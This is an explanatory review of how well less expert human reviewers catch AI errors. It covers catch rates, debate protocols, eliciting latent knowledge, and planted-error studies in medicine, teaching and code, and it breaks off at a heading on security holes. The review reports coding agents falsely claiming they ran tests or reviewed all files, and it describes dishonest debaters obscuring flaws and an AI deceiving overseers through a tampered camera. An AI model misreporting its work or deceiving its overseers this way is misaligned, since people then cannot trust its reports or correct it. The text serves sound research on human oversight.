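# Which AI errors can less expert human reviewers catch?

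## Three classes of error and how catching them is measured

Artificial intelligence systems write software, answer research questions, draft legal documents and summarise medical records. A person usually has to check the result before anyone relies on it. This is called human review or, in law and policy, human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can monitor them while they are in use and disregard or reverse their output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that such oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. This is difficult because the reviewer is often less expert in the work than the system that did it.

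A *weaker reviewer* is a person who checks an AI's work with less skill, knowledge, time or information than the AI had when producing it. The term describes the reviewer's situation, so even a senior engineer is a weaker reviewer of a two-thousand-line change if they have only four minutes to check it.

Some of the gap in skill between AI systems and their reviewers is deliberate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers build many AI systems to outdo human experts, then ask humans to catch the mistakes. Reviewers may also lack knowledge of the particular work they are checking. Spinellis (2026) explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, or the change will fail. Reviewers don't need that understanding to approve an AI-written change that has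 already passed automated checks, so they may approve it while wrongly believing they understand it.

Software companies can measure how short of time reviewers are, because every proposed change (a "pull request") leaves a record of who looked at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. It found that the load per reviewer doubled and that approvals without comment made up a growing share of the remaining human review. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% reported more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Of the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review.

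Reviewers can also lack information about what the AI did. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own, sometimes for hours, and developers rarely follow each step. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's final report is therefore often the main account anyone reads of its work.

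### One bug fix, three errors

Suppose a shop's customer search finds nothing when a clerk types a name in capital letters. A coding agent changes the code to fix this and writes a short summary of the change. The clerk's search now works, but the agent's work has three errors.

First, the summary opens with a claim that the agent changed one file, then lists edits to three. This is a *surface error*, one that an attentive lay reader can see in the output itself. Surface errors include contradictions and absurd claims. Yang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent added four items to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that could be, the agent recounted and found ten.

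Second, the new code pastes whatever the clerk types into a command to the database. This allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program carries them out (SQL is the language in which programs address databases). A few characters can make the search condition true for every row, so that the search returns the whole customer table. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends the standard remedy of sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. The flaw is visible in the code, but only to someone who knows what it looks like, which makes it an *expertise error*. A test of whether the search works will not reveal it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 security failures in agents' repairs, and 41 of them were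 vulnerabilities that the original code did not have.

Expertise errors occur in every field that has specialists. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), a scientist and a model developer assessed the same AI answer about how a team tested a microphone array. Both noticed that something was missing, but only the scientist saw that the answer also mixed up the order of the tests.

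Third, the agent ends its summary by claiming that it ran the full set of tests and that all of them passed, but it ran none. Even a leading database expert could not discover this from the code and the summary. This is a *hidden-information error*, meaning that the evidence is in what the model saw, did or computed, but not in its output. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes similar cases. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required files in both trial cases, although it had never run the version it delivered. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared their final answers with logs of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not opened every file, and in four out of five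 of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

### The class depends on the reviewer, the time and the tools

The class an error falls into depends on the reviewer as well as the error. The SQL injection hole is an expertise error for the shop's manager, but a security engineer could easily spot it.

Even among professional programmers, some catch an error easily, others catch it only after a hint, and others miss it even then. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 80 participants, most of them working developers, a code change containing an SQL injection vulnerability. Fifty-two reported it unprompted. The researchers then told the rest that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and 13 more found it. Several of these 13 explained that they had been checking for good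 programming practice and had needed a reminder to think about security. The other 15 never found it, and some of them said they had not known that such code was a vulnerability.

Tools also affect which errors a less expert reviewer can catch. A manager who pastes a suspicious line into a web search, or runs a security scanner over the code, may learn in a minute what would otherwise take a specialist. Checklists can help experts too. The one that Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up seemed to help scientists notice invented details and wrong citations they had missed. For hidden-information errors, the useful tool is a test or a log. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent gave an assurance that a rebuilt plugin would start without hanging, based on a trial with a stand-in for the real service, but the plugin hung when the user started it.

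The claim about the tests becomes a surface error when the reviewer has the agent's log, since anyone can search the log for a test command and find none. But someone still has to check the log, which is often long. When Yang and colleagues gave an AI model the full record and asked it to find unfaithful claims in the report, it flagged 59.7% of those the researchers had identified. A detector they built for the purpose flagged 87.0%.

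Errors can also become harder to catch. A reviewer who has time to read only the summary never sees the database command, so the injection hole is as hidden from them as the missing test run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ordinary reasons people miss cues that are in principle available to them: poor interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training.

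### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they flag as wrong. Their *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that they flag as wrong. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because someone who flags every output will have a perfect catch rate.

When errors are fairly rare, the share of all decisions that are correct is a misleading measure of a reviewer's performance. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. This reviewer flags 4 of the 10 wrong outputs and 9 of the 90 correct ones, which makes 4 + 81 = 85 correct decisions. Someone who approves everything unread makes 90 correct decisions and catches no errors.

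| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% catch rate, 10% false-alarm rate | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 10 |

A reviewer who catches some errors can still be less accurate overall than one who approves everything. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, a reviewer beats blanket approval on overall accuracy only when *p* × *C* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*. If one output in ten is wrong and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the reviewer must catch more than 90% of the errors, so one who catches 40% does worse than blanket approval. If half the outputs are wrong, that reviewer decides 65 of 100 cases correctly, against 50 for blanket approval. An experimenter can therefore make the same reviewers look useful or useless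 by changing the share of outputs that are wrong.

These figures are realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, which included errors the experimenters had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They also did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

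Psychologists have a standard way of separating a person's eye for errors from the person's readiness to raise an alarm. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates it with a memory test in which people say whether they have seen a face before. One person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. Averaging the correct answers gives 84% for the first and 74% for the second, yet their memories are equally good. The second person just says "yes" on weaker evidence. The measure that brings this out is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the typical signal from an old face and the typical signal from a new one, in standard deviations:

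*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Both people score about 2. For a reviewer of AI work, the hit rate is the catch rate. The reviewer in the table scores about 1. Someone who flags outputs at random scores 0, no matter how many errors they catch.

A study therefore has to include correct outputs as well as wrong ones, and many do not. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), for example, planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, and notes that this method measures catches and misses but not false alarms. Studies also differ in what they count as a catch. Some credit any rejection of a wrong output, while others credit only a comment that identifies the actual flaw. The stricter rule matters because reviewers can be suspicious for the wrong reason. In a second version of the code from Braz and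 colleagues, which had a different vulnerability, several people who missed the vulnerability had mistaken an unrelated bug for it.

Reviewers catch a class of error *reliably* if their catch rate is high, their false-alarm rate is tolerable, and the result repeats across studies. The tolerable rate depends on the stakes. The reviewer in the table raises 9 false alarms for 4 catches, which is acceptable if a missed error does more than about 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true of a hole in a customer database but may not be true of a typo in an internal memo.

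### Omissions and deference

All three errors in the bug fix are *errors of commission*: they put something wrong into the output. An *error of omission* leaves out something that should be there. The agent might have failed to write a test for the new search, or neglected to mention that one of its edits had not worked. Omissions occur in every class, and they give the reviewer no wrong sentence to stumble over. The first errors that the makers of *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* wrote into papers were so basic that AI models found them at once, and to get harder ones they had to delete text. (Research on automation also uses the two words for the human's own lapses: following a bad recommendation is a commission, and overlooking a problem that the machine did not mention is an omission.)

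*Deference* means accepting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without checking it independently. Human-factors researchers call the general tendency automation bias, and the AI Act uses the same term when it requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Deference is easy to mistake for ignorance in the data, because a reviewer who could have found the error but never looked has the same catch rate as one who looked but did not understand. To tell them apart, an experimenter can have a comparable group do the task without seeing the AI's answer or, as Braz and colleagues did, warn the reviewers and let them look again.

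### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why, and for which kinds of work, checking an answer sometimes takes less skill than producing it. Experiments in which researchers plant errors give the clearest catch rates because the researchers know which errors there were to find, though planted errors may be easier to catch or odder than natural ones. Studies of AI critics, models that point out possible flaws for a human to judge, show whether the critics raise the catch rate and how many false alarms they produce.

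*Sandwiching* experiments focus on expertise errors. Non-experts oversee a model that is better than they are at a task, and experts supply the correct answers for scoring. In debate experiments, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. In many of these experiments the judge cannot see the evidence, which makes them relevant to hidden information. Radiology, where a second doctor often reads the same images, shows what a second trained reader adds.

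Records of everyday review capture real errors and real deadlines, but they mostly preserve the errors that somebody noticed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of the breakdowns. They could count a breakdown only if the developer had objected to something in the conversation, so the figure omits false reports that developers believed and can't be used to calculate a catch rate. Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of work reports, whether or not anyone had complained, and checked each against the agent's log. Of the 435 reports, 37% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

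## Why some work can be checked by people who could not do it

The shop manager in the bug-fix example would not recognise an SQL injection hole in the code. A security engineer can still prove to the manager that the hole exists by typing a few characters into the search box and bringing up the whole customer table. Anyone can see that result, even though it takes a specialist to work out which characters to type.

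Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a *certificate*: it is hard to find but easy to check. Is 8,633 the product of two smaller numbers? Finding out takes a lot of trial division, unless someone offers the certificate 89 × 97, which a schoolchild can multiply out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the standard definition in a form that suits human review. A type of yes-or-no question has certificates if there is a checking procedure *M*, with a time limit, such that for every case *x*:

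the answer is yes if and only if there is some *y* for which *M*(*x*, *y*) accepts.

In their version, *M* may consult a human's judgement. The "if" half protects a weaker reviewer because it means no false certificate will pass, however clever its maker.

The definition covers only "yes" answers. If the question is "does this code have a bug?", a failing test is a certificate for "yes", but a passing test doesn't certify "no" because the bug may be in a case that nobody tested. So a less expert reviewer can often confirm a specific reported error, but can rarely confirm that the work has no errors.

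A failing test proves an error only if the test checks for the right behaviour. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for programming tasks. The models added requirements that were not in the task descriptions, and only 19–42% of the correct solutions passed their tests. A reviewer who relied on those tests would wrongly reject at least 58% of correct solutions.

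### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

The strongest certificates are formal proofs, which spell out every step down to the basic rules of logic so that a computer can check them. Mathematicians mostly use a program called Lean for this (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Writing such proofs by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI systems began to produce formal proofs of major theorems within days or weeks.

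*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes the largest computer-checked proof so far, which covers the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it as about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the steps, because Lean checks them.

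People still have to check that the formal statement means what its authors intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

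A mathematician who knows Lean would notice that mistake at once. The statement of the classification is much harder to check, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. The Xena post says its writer has met nobody who claims to have checked those carefully, and it describes the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof in Lean would rule out a definition that wrongly left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and Lean would accept no proof. But a definition loose enough to cover any leftover group would make the theorem easy to prove and worthless, and only a reader could notice that.

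Sometimes the code proves a theorem other than the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of these, according to the same post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and its code proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

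Formal proof cuts what an expert must read from millions of lines to thousands, but an expert still has to read those. Most work that people review, such as a legal brief or a summary of a patient's history, has no formal statement to prove.

### Omissions

The classification of finite simple groups is the claim that a list of them is complete. Someone could refute it by producing one finite simple group that is not on the list, but proving that no such group exists took 15,000 pages.

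Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about review in general. A reviewer can point to any item in an output and ask whether it belongs, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it. To be sure that nothing is missing, the reviewer has to think of everything that belongs in the output, which was the author's job. The classification shows that a proof of completeness can sometimes replace the full list, but also how much work such a proof can take.

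The experiments behind this argument tested language models, so they can only suggest what people would do. The models reviewed answer keys with planted errors and found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate on correct keys by 30 percentage points for wrongly included items and by 9 points for missing ones. The 9-point difference could be due to chance.

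Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI judges of medical notes. The judges had the transcript of the consultation and scored two versions of the note, one of them flawed. Across eight designs, they scored the flawed version lower 79–94% of the time when it contained added or altered material, but only 50–63% of the time when it was missing a fact (chance is 50%). Rewording the question did not help, but it helped to have the AI first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One system that worked this way detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Another detected 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

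How hard the list is to produce depends on the reviewer and the task. A person with the transcript can rebuild the list from it. Without the transcript, a doctor still knows that a note should mention allergies and current medication, but a lay reader may not. For some sets, a short rule can replace the list. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write such a rule as a program instead of listing the members, the results were almost perfect. The argument therefore applies fully only to a reviewer who has no source, checklist or rule.

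### Long arguments

Suppose a report reaches its conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the reviewer has time to check 10 steps picked at random. Even a reviewer who never misjudges a step will find the error only 10% of the time. A reviewer who recognises the error only 40% of the time when they check that step will find it 4% of the time.

Spot checks work better on an argument that can survive a few mistakes. If a 100-step argument fails only when at least 10 steps are wrong, 10 random checks of a failed argument will include a wrong step at least 67% of the time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) concludes that people can rely on spot checks either when the argument is short enough for them to find a single flaw or when only many flaws together could overturn it.

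Mathematical proofs usually have neither advantage. While translating the classification, Axiom's team found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that they had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the proof. The theorem is true but its proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), dates the faulty claim to 1986 and names a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), which mathematicians could have found at any time in the forty years since.

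A reviewer would do much better with a helper who could point to the flaw. AI debate applies this idea by having one system attack the work that another defends. If the attacker can identify which half of a 1,024-step argument contains the mistake, then which quarter, and so on, the reviewer has only one step left to check after ten rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a dispute over a large code change might go. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the attacker objects to one step, a call to an outside library. The defender cites the library's documentation, but the attacker replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up a version number.

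### Obfuscated arguments

Debate only works if the opposing debater can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In one example, a dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and no efficient method of finding them is known. To support the claim, the debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. At most two of these assertions are false. Both debaters know that at least one is false, but neither can say which. If the judge picks a range at random, the assertion about it will almost certainly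 be true.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that this trick would fool a judge for long, since an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They are more worried about ordinary arguments, for which they give a general recipe. To defend a false conclusion *F*, the arguer chooses a claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of these two claims is wrong, the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false. Neither the arguer nor an opponent with the same knowledge knows which. The arguer can then defend each of the two claims in the same way, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

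In trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments often looked similar. Two of the honest arguments they wrote out each reached around 30 sub-questions before they were half done. In both kinds of debate, the judge faces a long argument that one side calls sound and the other calls flawed, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

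Experts often know things through concepts and experience that can't be briefly explained in steps a layperson can follow. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that a human can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the version that another AI can judge is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with new rules, under which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judges a small question directly. The prover gains points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with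 more points for bigger errors.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can rate each one 90% likely to be true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover also gets an opening reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with its main claim, but the estimator can rate that claim as unlikely. So the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

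An honest prover can be sure of winning only under two assumptions. The first is that it can answer all its own subclaims correctly. The second is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the subclaims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

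For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the conclusion changed, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ = 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk.

The smaller ρ is, the more the protocol improves on random checking. With three rounds of ten subclaims each, a judge who picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw in about one of every 10³ = 1,000 debates. Under the new rules, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ³. If ρ is 4, this is about 64 debates, but if every subclaim has to hold, ρ is 10 and the number is about 1,000.

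The estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover without stability, and its computing effort is comparable to the prover's as long as each round has only a few subclaims. But the protocol also rejects true conclusions when the prover can't find a stable argument for them. In the terms used for reviewers, it accepts false alarms to avoid misses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could send mathematical subclaims to Lean and keep debate for looser evidence.

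The result is about training and holds on average over many questions, so a judge cannot use it to tell whether a particular answer is right. It also assumes that the human's verdict in the last round is correct. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in an early version of the theorem.

### The diamond and the camera

In all these cases, someone with enough skill and time could find the error in the work itself. But *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case where the reviewer may be looking at a perfect picture of a situation that isn't real.

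Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. People would approve of the video from a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but they would also approve of the video from a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it goes on showing one.

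To predict the second video correctly, the system must somehow have worked out that the camera would show a false picture. Trainers could teach it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can reward correct answers only when they know the truth themselves. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways of answering that would do equally well in those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

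| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a false picture | No | Yes |

Training covers the first two rows, where the answers are identical, and the danger is in the third.

Expertise cannot help a reviewer distinguish two situations from identical images. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two worlds that produce exactly the same images, one with the diamond in place and one with a hacked camera. If an expert who sees only the image flags it as suspicious with probability *r*, then *r* is both the catch rate in the hacked world and the false-alarm rate in the safe one. Because the two rates are equal, the expert's sensitivity (*d′*) is 0, and greater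 caution would raise both rates together.

In the full thought experiment, the reviewer also sees the planned actions, and expertise does help in judging those, up to a point. An engineer might recognise a command that freezes the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether better experts could supply better training data, and look for ways this could fail.

One proposal is to have expert operators run the vault themselves, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. If the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, an ordinary observer may well miss the ones the operators exploit, so the system could no longer succeed by imitating such an observer. But it could still succeed by imitating an ideal observer who checks all hundred, and that observer would miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors unknown to any human.

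AI assistants might help people discover such facts. However, the vault system learned by fitting itself to data, and reaching the same knowledge in a form that people understand could take much more computing power. People might instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. That model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", and then they could not use it to answer the question.

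These are worst cases, because Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They leave open which kind of answering real training would produce. For today's reviewers, the simpler and more important lesson from the two identical images is that they need evidence from another source. To check the coding agent's claim that it ran its tests, they can read the log or run the tests again. In the vault, they could add more sensors, although Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on those against a system capable enough to fool the added sensors too.

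### Predictions for the experiments

Taken together, these arguments predict which kinds of help should raise a weaker reviewer's catch rate for each class of error.

| Help for the reviewer | Surface errors | Expertise errors | Hidden-information errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time and attention | Large gain | Small gain, unless the reviewer can look things up | No gain |
| More expertise | Small gain | Large gain | No gain |
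| A critic that points to the flaw | Some gain | Large gain if the reviewer can verify the point | Gain only if the critic brings new evidence |
| Logs, sources or a rerun | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

If specialists who see only the output are much better than lay reviewers at telling true reports of hidden events from false ones, either the theory is wrong or the output contained a clue. AI critics should help most when they supply something like a certificate, meaning evidence that the reviewer can check. When they offer only an opinion, a less expert reviewer has no good way to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the reviewer should catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

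Catch rates should also fall as outputs get longer if review time stays the same. Debate should make up for this only when the critic can find the flaw.

Reviewers should miss more omissions than errors of commission, and a checklist or the original source should narrow the gap, but this is the least certain of the predictions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted errors of both kinds about equally often, so AI judges' greater difficulty with omissions may not carry over to trained people.

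## Experiments with planted errors in documents and code

In a planted-error experiment, researchers insert an error into a document or program they believe to be correct, ask people to review it, and count how many report the error. If they also include unchanged material, they can calculate a false-alarm rate.

Good errors are hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Without those checks, a reviewer who correctly saw nothing missing would have been counted as overlooking an omission.

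### Omissions in medical text

Several large health systems in the United States use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician can then edit or replace the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. In one study, which used 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Clinicians therefore have to notice an occasional dangerous draft among many harmless ones.

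Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians review AI-drafted messages containing planted errors, a task within the physicians' own field. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions.

The lack of a gap between the two kinds of error is more surprising than the low catch rate, since omissions should in theory be harder to find. Physicians may already have a rough answer in mind after reading a patient's question, and can compare the draft with that. Or many of them may have skimmed the drafts. Someone who skims will miss a wrong dose as easily as a missing warning, so skimming could hide a difference that would appear with careful reading. The catch rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

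*For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, however, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. Even if people catch omissions as often as other errors, most of the errors they miss will be omissions. In three audits of AI-written notes that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of all errors.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians find when they have the source beside them and know to look for missing content. Three clinicians did 75 reviews of AI-written summaries of either doctor-patient conversations or hospital records. They highlighted important passages in the source that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. Without help, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took about 11 minutes per review.

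The summarising model made these omissions itself; they were not planted. Another model, GPT-5, listed them in advance by comparing each summary with its source, so the catch rate depends on how good that list was. When two clinicians marked omissions in a sample of the documents, their lists also differed, scoring 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for conversations on a scale where 1 means identical lists. GPT-5's agreement with them was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. A careful clinician would therefore have found roughly two thirds to four fifths of the listed omissions, and it is fairer to compare the 50.4% with that range than with 100%.

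"Omission" also has a looser meaning for the hospital records. They average 115 sentences, and GPT-5 classified nearly half of these as important content missing from the summary, or about 56 sentences per record compared with about 6 per conversation. A clinician who highlights only half of those 56 sentences in 11 minutes may think that a short summary doesn't need the rest.

In 37 of the 75 reviews, the clinicians also saw automatic flags on source sentences that the summary had probably left out. They highlighted 60.3% of the omissions themselves in these reviews, although the increase over reviews without flags could be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, 79.0%, which counts an omission as covered if either the clinician or the software marked it, whether or not the clinician corrected it. When the researchers had a model check the edited summaries, omissions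 had fallen by similar amounts with and without the flags.

The 50.4% rate for Bedi and colleagues' clinicians is higher than the rate for the physicians who reviewed patient messages, but the source document was not their only advantage. The clinicians also knew what kind of error to look for and worked through one document at length. They all had the source, so the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

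### Wrong scores for teaching videos

*EduPanel* did include a check on false alarms. The researchers asked 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, to rate 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos on their own, then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality and stated how far they agreed. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them about the changes.

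The experts' catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% come from this second round, in which an expert "caught" a wrong score by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5. The catch rate rose with the size of the error:

| Planted score differed from the AI's original by | Catch rate | *d′*, assuming 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

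The experts let 45% of the planted four-point errors pass, even though an error of that size replaces the best possible score with the worst, or the reverse.

They did so even though they had already worked out their own scores. This may be partly because experts disagree about teaching anyway. In the first round, their scores for the same quality of the same video typically varied by about one point around the average, so a score that is off by two points can look like an ordinary difference of opinion. This explanation would not apply to reviewers of work with a more definite right answer, such as a sum.

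Experts who missed a planted error usually did not adopt it. They rarely changed their own scores after seeing a planted one, and when they did, only 17% of the changes moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one. They had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so it cannot show how large that protection was.

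### Finding the wrong step in a chain of reasoning

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may read those steps to decide whether to trust the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of the steps affects how well people can find a wrong one. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. The tasks were school-level arithmetic, questions that combine facts from several passages, and logic puzzles. They required no specialist knowledge, and the reasoning usually had about four steps.

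In the error-finding part of the experiment, each participant saw one problem in six layouts. Some versions were correct, and others contained one planted error, either a miscalculation or a false assumption. The participant had to pick the faulty step or say that there was none.

| Layout | Faulty step found | False alarms on correct versions | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
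| Smaller questions answered in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| General template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular layout, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors and produced many false alarms. Participants thought the best layout for locating errors was one that split the problem into smaller questions. With it, they found nearly all the errors but also reported errors in a fifth of the correct versions. With plain reasoning, they found more of the errors and raised fewer false alarms.

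The percentages make the differences between layouts look more certain than they are. Each row is based on at most 50 judgements, split between the two rates, so one or two people may account for a gap of a few points. The layouts also did not contain exactly the same errors, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the fact-combining questions in only two of the six layouts.

Participants achieved the high catch rates at the top of the table in favourable conditions. They read a short text on an easy subject and were asked directly whether it contained an error. They could also compare versions of the same problem, and a correct version may have helped them spot the faulty one. A reviewer at work usually gets only one version of a much longer text.

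### Security holes in code

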